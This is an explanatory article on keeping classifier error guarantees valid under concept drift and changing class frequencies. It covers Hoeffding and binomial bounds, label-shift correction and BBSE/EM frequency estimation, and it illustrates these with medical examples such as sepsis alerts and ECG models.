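# Concept drift and changing class frequencies: keeping error guarantees valid after deployment

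## What an error guarantee promises, and how deployment data can change

A classifier is a program that assigns each case, such as an X-ray image, an email or a card payment, to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers usually measure how often a classifier errs before anyone relies on it. Sometimes they also give an error guarantee, which is a statement, proved under stated assumptions, that errors stay below a given level with a given probability. One of those assumptions is nearly always that the cases met in use resemble the cases in the measurement. Concept drift is a general term for changes over time in how inputs and classes are related, though authors differ on what it covers.

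CC-Cruiser, a system for diagnosing childhood cataracts, was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a later trial at several hospitals across China, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*. Its error rate rose from under 2% to over 11%. The pilot figure may have been correct for the patients in that study, but it did not hold for those in the trial.

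### From a measured error rate to a guarantee

Developers compute the guarantee on source data, which has distribution p, and then use the classifier on deployment data, which has distribution q. Each case has an input x, such as an image or lab values, and a true class y. For a held-out error estimate, developers run the classifier on n labelled source cases that were not used in training and report the fraction R̂ that it gets wrong. R̂ estimates the true error rate R, the probability of an error on a new case from p.

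A confidence bound adds a margin to R̂ for bad luck in the draw. The standard tool is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Applied to errors, it reads

P(R ≥ R̂ + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Suppose the classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 held-out cases and the developers accept δ = 5%. The margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so they can state with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 8.9%. Testing on four times as many cases would halve the margin.

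The inequality holds for any p and any classifier, good or bad, as long as the classifier is final before anyone looks at the held-out cases and each case is drawn independently from p. Ten scans of one patient, for example, are not ten independent draws. R is an error rate under p, and the 5% covers only the chance of an unlucky sample from p, so a larger n does not help if q differs from p. Boracchi and Ditzler, in a tutorial on learning from changing data, make the same point with a one-dimensional classifier whose error stays under control only while the draws remain independent and from one distribution.

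Some systems give a prediction set, a list of candidate classes in place of one answer. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true class, and it is typically guaranteed to be at least 90%. To achieve this, developers set a threshold using a calibration set of labelled cases held out from training. The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case, taken together, are equally likely to arrive in any order. This is slightly weaker than independence. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. If there are 99 calibration cases, exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, from least to most odd, so a threshold that admits the 90 least odd will admit it with probability 90%. Under drift, the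 new case differs systematically from the earlier ones, and this argument fails.

Coverage is easy to over-read. The 90% is an average over new cases and also over the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage of the particular threshold they end up with scatters around 90% with a standard deviation of about three points. Nor does 90% apply to each patient. Sets that always contain the truth for the easier 80% of patients, and miss it half the time for the rest, have 90% coverage. (Sets that list every class have 100% coverage and no use at all, so the size of the sets matters too.)

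### Two ways for the data to change

The joint distribution of inputs and classes splits into two factors:

p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y).

The first factor, p(y), gives the class frequencies, also called class priors or, in medicine, prevalences. The second, p(x | y), is the distribution of inputs within each class. If both factors are the same in deployment as in the source data, the joint distribution is also the same, and the guarantee carries over. Any change in the joint distribution must therefore come from a change in the class frequencies, in the distribution of inputs within classes, or in both.

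When only the class frequencies change, the change is called label shift, or prior probability shift. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) were motivated by medical diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. An idealised outbreak is an example of label shift because more people have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms as before.

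In a real epidemic, it can be hard to tell whether the class frequencies changed or the patients within each class did. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. They did not measure accuracy, so the new error rate can't be calculated from these counts. Hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker population on the wards. The higher share could reflect more sepsis, sicker patients among those without sepsis (a within-class change), or both.

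A new scanner is a clearer example of within-class change. Finlayson and colleagues describe a hip-fracture model that had learned to depend on the scanner's make and model. Replacing the scanner changes the images of both broken and unbroken hips, but not the share of hips that are broken. Adversaries change the inputs within a class on purpose. Boracchi and Ditzler note that new fraud strategies keep appearing in card payments, and that genuine purchases also change over time.

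Label frequencies can change even when the patients do not. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which the prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories abruptly rose or fell by more than 20% when US insurers switched to a new edition of the international disease codes. Because each code now covered a different set of patients, the inputs within each class had very likely changed too, even though a table of frequencies would look like label shift.

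Whether a change is pure label shift also depends on how finely the classes are divided. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the example of ecologists who count plankton in broad groups. If one species blooms, its group becomes more common and also looks different on average, so there is a change within the class. If the ecologists labelled each species separately, the same bloom would be pure label shift. A new kind of fraud within a single "fraud" class has the same effect. Broad classes like these are probably a common reason why the assumption of pure label shift fails in practice.

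An entirely new class is the extreme case. Its source frequency is zero, so re-weighting the source data cannot show what its inputs look like.

The two factors describe what changed in the data, but not why it changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drifts by the mechanism that produces them. In one of its examples, a hospital starts to see a different range of disease severity. The observed link between a treatment and recovery changes, so someone who sees only that link could easily conclude that the treatment has stopped working, although it works as well as before.

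### Covariate shift, concept drift and Bayes' rule

The joint distribution can also be written as p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how common each input is and p(y|x) is the probability of each class given that input. Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of older patients and 1% of younger ones, and a clinic's share of older patients rises from 50% to 80%. The risk at each age stays the same, but the disease's overall frequency rises from 5.5% to 8.2%, and the share of older people among the healthy rises from 48% to 78%. Covariate shift therefore normally changes the distribution of inputs within classes, and often changes the class frequencies too. The exception, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls degenerate, is when the input determines the class with certainty. Label shift and covariate shift can then hold at once.

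Label shift, for its part, alters p(y|x). Write w(y) = q(y)/p(y) for the importance weight of class y, the factor by which its frequency has grown or shrunk. If p(x|y) is unchanged, Bayes' rule gives

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σₖ w(k) p(k|x),

where the sum runs over all classes k. Say a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. When 5% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has it with probability 30%. When an outbreak raises the frequency to 20%, that probability becomes 67%. Only inputs that could belong to one class alone escape the change.

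The outbreak is a concept drift under either of two definitions. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define a concept as the whole joint distribution, so they count any change in it as drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) does the same, and Barboza and colleagues report that most definitions do. Boracchi and Ditzler reserve "real" drift for changes in p(y|x), which the outbreak also changes.

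*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) excludes changes in class frequencies from "concept shift". For problems where the class causes the input, it defines the term as a change in p(x|y) while p(y) stays the same. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University use nearly the same definition and trace the name to psychology, where a person had mastered the concept "triangle" if they could tell which shapes belonged to it. In that sense, an influenza outbreak doesn't change the concept of influenza, because the criteria for having the disease stay the same. Definitions differ on whether a concept is a rule for membership or a probability, but the mathematics is the same either way, so it is safer to name the factor that changed, such as p(y) or p(x|y).

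| Change | Class frequencies | Inputs within a class | Class given the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | change | same | changes where classes overlap |
| Covariate shift | may change | change, as a rule | same |
| Concept shift, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it where the class causes the input | same | change | changes, as a rule |
| New class | change | unknown for the new class | changes |

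Many changes fit none of the first three rows. Webb and colleagues describe a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate, and then halves the defect rate of one. The overall defect rate falls to 7.5%, and the improved product's share of all defects falls from a half to a third, so both factors change even though the product mix stays the same. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such joint changes were rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. Later proposals, which *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) reviews, make some joint changes tractable by restricting the form the change may take.

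That paper also concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge, which in practice means a view about causes. The shift is treated as label shift if the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, and as covariate shift if the input produces the class. Moreno-Torres and colleagues include the causal direction in their definitions. Webb and colleagues object that many real problems probably mix the two directions, which seems right. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use card fraud as an example of behaviour determining the class, but one could equally say that the fraud produces the behaviour, because a thief with a stolen card makes the unusual purchases.

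### How fast the change comes

Any of these changes can be sudden, gradual or recurring. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* marks each drift by a starting and an ending point, which coincide when the drift is sudden. It defines a gradual drift as one in which the old and new distributions coexist for a time and cases come increasingly from the new one. If f is the new distribution's share, the data follow (1 − f) × old + f × new, with f rising from 0 to 1. In an example from Webb and colleagues, fraud kept changing after the introduction of chip cards, until every customer had a new card. They class this as "incremental" drift, a steady movement from the old distribution to the new, though usage of these words varies. Influenza is an example of a recurring change because it returns every winter.

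Whether a change looks sudden depends on how often someone checks for it. In the sepsis counts, the share of patients with alerts was 9% in the week of the first COVID-19 case, then 11%, 15%, 21% and 23% in the following weeks. A hospital that reviews its software once a year would see an abrupt change, while one that checks daily would see a gradual one. The pace of change also limits which remedies work. If the data change suddenly and then settle, a fresh calibration set restores the guarantee once there are enough new labels. During a gradual change, the calibration cases are already out of date by the time anyone has labelled them. If a change recurs, the threshold used last time, such as last winter's, may work again.

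### Each class, the average case, the long run

People who say that a system "errs at most 5% of the time" may mean any of three things, and drift affects them differently.

A per-class guarantee limits the error rate among cases that truly belong to each class. For example, it might promise that at most 5% of septic patients are missed and at most 5% of the others are flagged. These rates depend only on p(x|y), so the guarantee still holds under label shift, but a change within a class can break it. The rates alone don't determine how likely a flagged patient is to have sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of the Epic model at four US health systems, using the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients went on to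 have sepsis, depending on the site. That share depends on how common sepsis is and on the false-alarm rate, and both differed between sites.

Hoeffding's bound and ordinary coverage concern average performance on new cases drawn from the whole population. This average weights each class's error rate by the class's frequency, so a change in either can break the guarantee. The average can also hide a useless system. If 5% of patients have sepsis, software that never raises an alert has a 5% error rate but misses every sepsis case.

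A long-run guarantee means that the fraction of errors among the first T cases that actually arrive ends up near or below the chosen level as T grows. Some methods that adjust themselves as true labels come in provably meet this guarantee without any assumptions about p or q, which makes it the hardest of the three for drift to break. But it allows very bad stretches. If a hospital's prediction sets contained the right diagnosis every time for ten months, and only 40% of the time during a two-month epidemic, they would average 90% for the year, given the same number of patients each month.

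## How class frequencies move the error rate, and bounds that hold for any mix

Write e(k) for a classifier's error rate among cases that truly belong to class k. The overall error rate in deployment is the frequency-weighted average of these class error rates:

R_q = Σₖ q(k) e(k).

The source error rate R_p is the same sum with p(k) in place of q(k). Label shift leaves every e(k) as it was, so the difference between the two sums is the whole effect of the shift:

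R_q − R_p = Σₖ (q(k) − p(k)) e(k).

With two classes, the right-hand side is the rise in the share of positives times the gap between the two class error rates. If the classifier erred equally often in both classes, its overall error rate would stay the same however the class frequencies changed.

### One detector in three populations

Take a detector that catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 2% of negatives, so its class error rates are 10% and 2%. Among 10,000 cases with 1,000 positives, it misses 100 positives and raises 180 false alarms, an error rate of 2.8%. Of its 1,080 flags, 900 are right. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, is therefore 83%. The same arithmetic for other frequencies gives:

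| Share of positives | Errors per 10,000 cases | Error rate | Precision | Positives among unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 missed, 198 false alarms | 2.1% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 100 missed, 180 false alarms | 2.8% | 83% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 400 missed, 120 false alarms | 5.2% | 97% | 6.4% |

When positives fall from 10% to 1% of cases, the error rate improves, but precision drops so far that two in three alerts are false. An operator who watched only the error rate would see only the improvement. When positives rise to 40%, the error rate nearly doubles, but precision improves.

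For any detector that makes both correct flags and false alarms, precision rises as positives become more common. The error rate rises here only because the share of positives this detector misses is larger than the share of negatives it wrongly flags. If it missed 2% of positives and wrongly flagged 10% of negatives, an increase in positives would raise precision and lower the error rate.

Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of positives than real practice does, because developers most need to test on the rare cases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which eleven teams built software to spot early cancerous changes in endoscopy images of Barrett's oesophagus, a gullet condition that raises the risk of cancer. The hidden test set held 23,176 images without such changes and 3,232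 with them, a ratio of about seven to one. The organisers expected about 100 to one in routine surveillance. With its threshold set to catch 90% of the positives, the best entry had a precision of 32% on the full test set. When the organisers resampled the positives to give a ratio of 100 to one, the median precision was 3.5%, or roughly 28 false alarms for every correct flag.

The change in class mix, with the class error rates held fixed, accounts for nearly all of that fall. A precision of 32% at seven to one implies that the system flagged about 27% of the negative images. At 100 to one, the same 27% gives a precision of 3.3%, close to what the organisers measured.

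The class mix can change which system looks best. Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, one team led on the full test set and another led when the class ratio was 100 to one.

Guidance for medical and biological software now tends to recommend this recalculation. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* advises recomputing predictive values for the intended population and stating the assumptions. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* recomputes them for every share of positive cultures from 5% to 15%, holding the class error rates fixed, and warns that this does not replace validation in other hospitals. The warning is fair because the recalculation assumes that the class error rates are the same in every population, as *Bayesian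 Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* makes explicit. The sepsis model in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues did not meet that assumption, since its false-alarm rate differed between health systems.

### A bound for every mix at once

Because the frequencies enter only as weights, a bound on each e(k) also bounds R_q for every possible q. Developers set aside nₖ labelled cases of each class k, measure the fraction ê(k) that the classifier gets wrong, and apply Hoeffding's inequality in each of the K classes with a failure probability of δ/K instead of δ:

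u(k) = ê(k) + √( ln(K/δ) / 2nₖ ).

Each bound fails with probability at most δ/K, so the chance that any of the K bounds fails is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, all of them hold together, and

R_q ≤ Σₖ q(k) u(k) ≤ maxₖ u(k)

for every set of frequencies q. The last expression is the worst mix, in which every case belongs to the class with the largest bound.

Suppose the developers test the detector on 500 positives and 500 negatives and accept δ = 5%. The margin is √(ln 40 / 1,000), or about 6.1 percentage points. If they observe 50 errors among the positives and 10 among the negatives, the class bounds are 16.1% and 8.1%. The overall bound is 8.9% at 10% positives, 11.3% at 40%, and at most 16.1% for any mix. The developers can run the test without knowing the deployment frequencies, and they don't need to repeat it when those frequencies change. They can also include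 as many positives as they like, because the calculation doesn't use the test set's class mix.

Hoeffding's margin is wasteful when errors are rare, since it is equally wide for an observed error rate of 2% and one of 50%. The exact binomial bound is tighter. It is the highest true error rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would still occur with probability δ/K. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should change how they report classification results and use a test-set bound. For the detector, the gain is large:

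| Upper bound on the error rate | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Positives (50 errors in 500) | 16.1% | 13.0% |
| Negatives (10 errors in 500) | 8.1% | 3.6% |
| Overall, 1% positives | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Overall, 10% positives | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| Overall, 40% positives | 11.3% | 7.4% |
| Overall, any mix | 16.1% | 13.0% |

The same two class bounds also give a lower bound on precision. With the exact version, precision is at least 73% when 10% of cases are positive and at least 19% when 1% are.

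The bound for the worst mix is usually far too pessimistic, because nobody expects to run a detector on a population made up entirely of positives. A bound over a plausible range of shares is more useful. R_q is linear in the share of positives, so its bound is largest at one end of the range. If the operator can rule out a share above 20%, the exact bound is 5.5%. If the range is estimated from data, the chance that it is wrong has to count toward the same 5%.

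Another option is to change the classifier to lower its error rate under the worst class mix. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe the min-max criterion, which picks the decision rule that would be best under the least favourable class frequencies. With two classes and a continuous score, this normally means moving the threshold until both class error rates are equal. If they are equal at 5%, the detector errs 5% of the time whatever the class mix. Its worst-case error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but its error rate at 10% positives rises from 2.8% to 5%. That seems worthwhile for a product that will go to hundreds of unknown sites, but not for a hospital that knows its case mix fairly well.

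### What rare classes cost

The number of cases per class affects the margin much more than the number of classes, K, which appears inside a logarithm. With 500 cases per class, going from two classes to ten raises the Hoeffding margin from 6.1 points to 7.3. With two classes and only 20 positives, the margin for positives is 30 points. The exact bound is tighter, but even if the detector gets all 20 right, it only shows that the miss rate is below 17%. To show a miss rate below 5%, the developers need 72 positives with no misses. If 1% of cases are positive and the developers label cases at random, they must label about 7,200 to find that many.

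How much a class's margin adds to the overall bound depends on how common the class is in deployment. If the class makes up 1% of deployment cases, a margin of 30 points adds only 0.3 points. It adds much more if the class was rare in the source data and then becomes common, as in an outbreak of a rare disease.

Re-weighting the individual errors can make the margin much wider. The developers count each error on a source case of class k as w(k) errors, average over all n source cases and apply Hoeffding's inequality once. The average has the right expected value, since p(k)w(k) = q(k), but a single error can now count as much as the largest weight, and the margin grows in proportion. Suppose 10 of 1,000 source cases are positive, and positives rise from 1% to 20% of cases. Each positive then has a weight of 20, so the margin grows from 3.9 points to 77. Inequalities that use the variance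 of the weighted errors give a margin narrower than 77 points. Separate margins of 43 points for positives and 4.3 for negatives, weighted 20 to 80, combine to about 12 points. That is still wide, and only more labelled positives will reduce it substantially.

### Correcting probabilities and thresholds

The class-wise bound applies to a classifier without modifying it, but a classifier tuned to the old class frequencies usually makes worse decisions under the new ones than it would if adjusted. Many classifiers output a probability for each class, and Bayes' rule can correct these probabilities for label shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the correction as q(y|x) ∝ w(y) p(y|x), with the results rescaled to sum to one. With two classes, the correction multiplies the odds (the probability of positive divided by the probability of negative) by w(positive)/w(negative).

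Suppose a score of 0.50 was right when 10% of cases were positive, and the share drops to 1%. The weights are 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 for positives and 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for negatives. The score's odds of 1 to 1 become 0.1 to 1.1, or 1 to 11, so the corrected probability is about 0.08. If the share had risen to 40% instead, the corrected probability would be about 0.86.

Given corrected class probabilities, the decision rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost. If both kinds of error cost the same, the rule flags a case when its probability of being positive exceeds 0.5. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1.

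Operators can either correct the scores or move the threshold, and the resulting decisions are identical. After the drop from 10% to 1%, a corrected threshold of 0.5 corresponds to 0.92 on the original scale, and a corrected threshold of 0.1 corresponds to 0.55. Neither change affects how the cases rank by score. If the original probabilities were accurate, the corrected rule that weights both kinds of error equally errs on at most 1% of cases at the new frequency, because it does no worse than flagging nothing, which errs on 1%.

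Changing the threshold also changes the class error rates, so the developers have to recount the errors before they quote a bound. They can reuse the held-out cases. For a two-class score, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, shows that the Hoeffding margin of 6.1 points holds for every threshold simultaneously. The developers can therefore move the threshold as often as the frequencies change without raising the chance that a bound fails above 5%. The exact binomial bound is tighter, but it holds only for a threshold fixed in advance.

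Correction is most often necessary because developers chose the class frequencies in the training data. For a rare condition, they commonly train a classifier on equal numbers of each class. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) reports that, without a correction, accuracy improves on the over-sampled class but almost always falls overall. The risk score in *Development and internal validation of VA-BLED for 1-year esophageal variceal bleeding risk* comes from a sample chosen so that half of the patients had the outcome. Its developers therefore shifted the log-odds until the average prediction matched assumed outcome frequencies of 5%, 10% and 15%, and derived separate cut-offs for each.

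Saerens and colleagues used a simulation to measure the gain from correcting for changed class frequencies. They trained a small neural network on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 in which the first class made up between 10% and 90% of cases, and repeated this ten times. At 10%, the uncorrected network was right 90.1% of the time, barely better than the 90% from always choosing the more common class. Correcting with the true frequencies raised its accuracy to 94.0%. When the first class made up between 40% and 60% of cases, the correction added at most 0.2 percentage points.

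### The correction on medical images and heart traces

Godau and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested such corrections on 30 medical image classification tasks. For each task, they used a balanced test set to represent development and subsampled other test data to represent deployment. The imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, ranged from 1 to 10. They checked whether the probabilities stayed accurate, the decisions stayed good, and the development scores still described performance.

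Temperature scaling, a popular way to make a network's probabilities more accurate, failed under these shifts. It divides the network's log-odds by a single constant fitted on held-out data. In a two-class problem, a score of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, so temperature scaling leaves it at 0.50. When positives drop from 10% to 1%, that score should become 0.08. This correction requires adding a constant to the log-odds, which affine recalibration, the remedy from Godau's group, can do.

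Adjusting the decisions to the deployment frequencies lowered expected cost by 25% on average across the 24 two-class tasks. Expected cost is the error decomposition with each kind of mistake multiplied by its cost. The 25% is an average relative reduction for ratios up to 10, so it is a poor guide to the reduction at 100 to one.

The largest gaps between development and deployment scores were in accuracy, F1 (a combination of precision and the share of positives caught) and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely predictions and true classes agree. All three depend on the class frequencies. For the 90%/2% detector, going from a balanced test set to one with ten negatives per positive raises accuracy from 94% to 97%, but lowers F1 from 0.94 to 0.86 and the Matthews coefficient from 0.88 to 0.84. The plain average of the two class accuracies stays at 94%.

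Godau and colleagues created the shifts by subsampling within each class, so label shift held by construction. Their experiment shows how much damage changed class frequencies can do on their own and how well the correction works when label shift holds, but not how often it holds between real hospitals. The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), also uses 30 tasks and adds evidence that operators can estimate the new frequencies from unlabelled deployment data.

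No one seems to have independently repeated the 30-task experiment yet. The winning team in the Barrett's contest, from the same division of the German Cancer Research Center as Godau, used affine recalibration for the expected ratio of 100 to one, but its win is not evidence for the recalibration. The contest's three metrics depend only on how a system ranks the images, and rescaling the final score with a positive slope doesn't change the ranking. The recalibration would matter only if someone had to choose a threshold or read a score as a probability.

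Better evidence comes from *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), which applied a public model trained on heart traces from a New York hospital to 45,878 patients of a hospital in Boston. The model gives a probability for structural heart disease in general and for eleven specific conditions, and its probabilities for the specific conditions were far too high in both cities. For fluid around the heart, the average prediction in Boston was 39%, although only 0.6% of patients had it on record. The model behaved as if half of all patients had each condition. Moving from 50% to a frequency π changes the log-odds by ln(π/(1 − π)), so Otabor and colleagues added that constant to the model's log-odds for each condition, taking π from the published training data. On the New York test set, the average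 gap between predicted and observed frequency fell from 25 percentage points to 1.4. In Boston, the gap fell from about 27 points to 2.3, although the correction used no diagnoses from Boston.

Correcting for class frequencies can't remove part of the remaining error in Boston. The model ranked a random patient with aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, above a random patient without it 86% of the time in New York but 78% of the time in Boston. Class frequencies don't affect that figure, so either the traces within each group differed or the two hospitals' data defined the condition differently. For fluid around the heart, the frequency used in the correction was also too high, because it came from New York and Boston's was lower. The corrected predictions still averaged about 2.2%, more than three times the recorded rate, and were less accurate than assigning 0.6% to everyone.

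## Estimating the new class frequencies from unlabelled data

The corrected scores and the bound for a known class mix both depend on the deployment frequencies q(y). Operators rarely know these frequencies, but they usually have plenty of unlabelled cases. Under label shift, they can estimate q(y) by running the classifier on those cases.

Take the detector that catches a share s = 0.90 of positives and wrongly flags a share f = 0.02 of negatives. If a share π of deployment cases is positive, the share of cases it flags is

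r = πs + (1 − π)f,

and solving for π gives

π = (r − f) / (s − f).

At a flag rate of 20%, π is 0.18/0.88, or about 20%. The estimate matches the flag rate only because missed positives and false alarms roughly cancel at that rate. At a flag rate of 3%, the formula gives 1.1%. Epidemiologists were using this correction for screening tests by 1966. Lipton and colleagues learned of that work after submitting their own paper on the subject.

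An error in r produces an error in π that is 1/(s − f) times as large. For this detector the factor is 1.1, so an estimate of π from 1,000 unlabelled cases has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. For a poor detector with s = 0.6 and f = 0.4, the factor is 5 and the standard deviation is about 8 points with the same number of cases. The operator would need about 30 times as many cases to match the better detector. Errors in s and f also affect the estimate, and more unlabelled data does not reduce them.

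An error guarantee can use an estimate of π if the guarantee's total failure probability includes the chance that the estimate is wrong. Suppose the developers saw 50 errors on 500 positives and 10 on 500 negatives, as before, and the detector flags 2,000 of 10,000 unlabelled cases. Four exact binomial bounds, each with a failure probability of 1.25%, put the miss rate below 13.4%, the false-alarm rate between 0.9% and 3.9%, and the flag rate below 20.9%. Together they limit π to about 23% and the overall error rate to 6.1%. An operator who knew that exactly 20% of cases were positive could lower the bound on the overall error rate to 5.5%, so under label shift the missing labels raise the bound only slightly.

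### Any number of classes

Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends the formula to K classes. It starts from the confusion matrix C, whose entry C(i, j) is the probability, in the source data, that the classifier predicts class i and the true class is j. Let μ(i) be the share of deployment cases for which it predicts i. If p(x|y) is unchanged, then

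μ(i) = Σⱼ C(i, j) w(j), or μ = Cw in matrix form.

Developers estimate C from labelled source cases and μ from unlabelled deployment cases, then compute w = C⁻¹μ. The new frequency of each class is p(j)w(j). With 10% positives in the source data and a deployment flag rate of 20%, the detector gives two equations:

0.090 w(positive) + 0.018 w(negative) = 0.20

0.010 w(positive) + 0.882 w(negative) = 0.80

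The solution is w(positive) = 2.05 and w(negative) = 0.88, which again makes about 20% of cases positive.

Besides label shift, the method requires that every deployment class occur in the source data and that C be invertible. The classifier can be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated, as long as no class's pattern of predictions is a weighted combination of the other classes' patterns. A classifier that cannot tell viral from bacterial pneumonia fails this condition. The developers can then merge the two classes and estimate their combined frequency, or replace the predicted classes with predicted probabilities, which sometimes differ between the two diseases even when the predicted classes do not.

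The error bound is a statement about how the error scales. With n labelled source cases and m unlabelled deployment cases, there is a constant A such that, with probability at least 1 − 3Kn⁻¹⁰ − 2Km⁻¹⁰,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (A/σ²) ( ‖w‖² ln n / n + K ln m / m ).

Here σ is the smallest singular value of C. It is zero when C cannot be inverted and small when C is close to non-invertible. The bound is worse when the shift is large, a source class is rare or the classifier is weak. It also applies only if n exceeds 80 ln(n)/σ². For the detector with 10% positives in the source data, σ is about 0.09, so the theorem requires about 116,000 labelled cases, far more than a usable estimate requires. If half the source cases are positive, σ rises to 0.43 and the requirement drops to about 3,500. This fits the advice of Lipton and colleagues to label equal numbers of each class when nothing is known about q.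 They also suggest choosing among candidate classifiers by σ, which developers can estimate before deployment.

The same reasoning gives a test for label shift. If C is invertible, the class frequencies are unchanged exactly when the shares of predicted classes are, so the operator can compare the classifier's outputs on source and deployment cases with a standard two-sample test. Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by removing some of the examples of one digit. With half of them removed, their test detected the change more often than a test on the raw images, and nearly as often as a test on the true labels.

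In their other experiments, they estimated the weights and retrained classifiers on re-weighted source data, again using MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The estimates improved faster with sample size than those of kernel mean matching, an earlier method that compares the inputs directly and could not handle more than about 8,000 cases. Re-weighting generally improved accuracy under large shifts. On very small data sets, BBSE did worse than kernel mean matching because it uses half the labelled cases to train the classifier and half to estimate C. As in the tests on medical images, the data were constructed so that label shift held.

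### Small samples

When C is nearly singular, a small error in its estimate can produce enormous weights, or negative ones, which Lipton and colleagues set to zero. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, pull the estimate towards no shift instead. Their method, RLLS, writes w = 1 + θ, so that θ = 0 means unchanged frequencies. It then chooses the θ that minimises

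‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where b̂ is the change in the shares of predicted classes between source and deployment data, and Δ reflects the uncertainty in Ĉ. The final weights are 1 + λθ̂, with λ between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction).

The resulting error bound does not require a minimum sample size. In practice, the method worked better with Δ set to a hundredth of its theoretical value, but according to the paper, this makes the bound much looser. The theory therefore motivates the estimator but does not give a useful error margin for the version used in practice.

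The experiments give a rough idea of when to correct. With 1,000 labelled source digits, in which five of the ten classes were rare, the unweighted classifier was best when there were only a few deployment cases. A partial correction did best between 10 and 500 cases, and the full correction did best above 1,000. Classifiers with a worse confusion matrix needed more cases before the full correction was worthwhile. RLLS outperformed BBSE throughout, but Azizzadenesheli and colleagues warn that unweighted training outperformed both in some settings.

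### Using the probabilities

A confusion matrix of predicted classes treats a case scored 0.51 the same as one scored 0.99. Saerens and colleagues, in the 2002 paper that also described the min-max rule, gave a procedure that uses the full probabilities. It is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general way of fitting a model when some of the data, here the true classes, are missing:

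1. Start with the source frequencies as the guess for q(y).
2. Correct every case's class probabilities for the current guess, using Bayes' rule.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all deployment cases. The averages are the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the detector gives a probability of 0.833 to every case it flags and 0.011 to every other case. These probabilities are correct when 10% of cases are positive. If the detector then flags 20% of cases, EM's estimate of the share of positive cases rises from 10% to 17.6%, 19.8%, 20.3% and 20.4%, and settles at the value that the simple formula gives. The results match because, with only two possible scores, EM has no information beyond the flag rate. When the scores vary more, EM gives confident cases more influence than doubtful ones.

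Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that the likelihood that EM maximises is concave. EM therefore cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, and any standard optimiser can replace the four steps.

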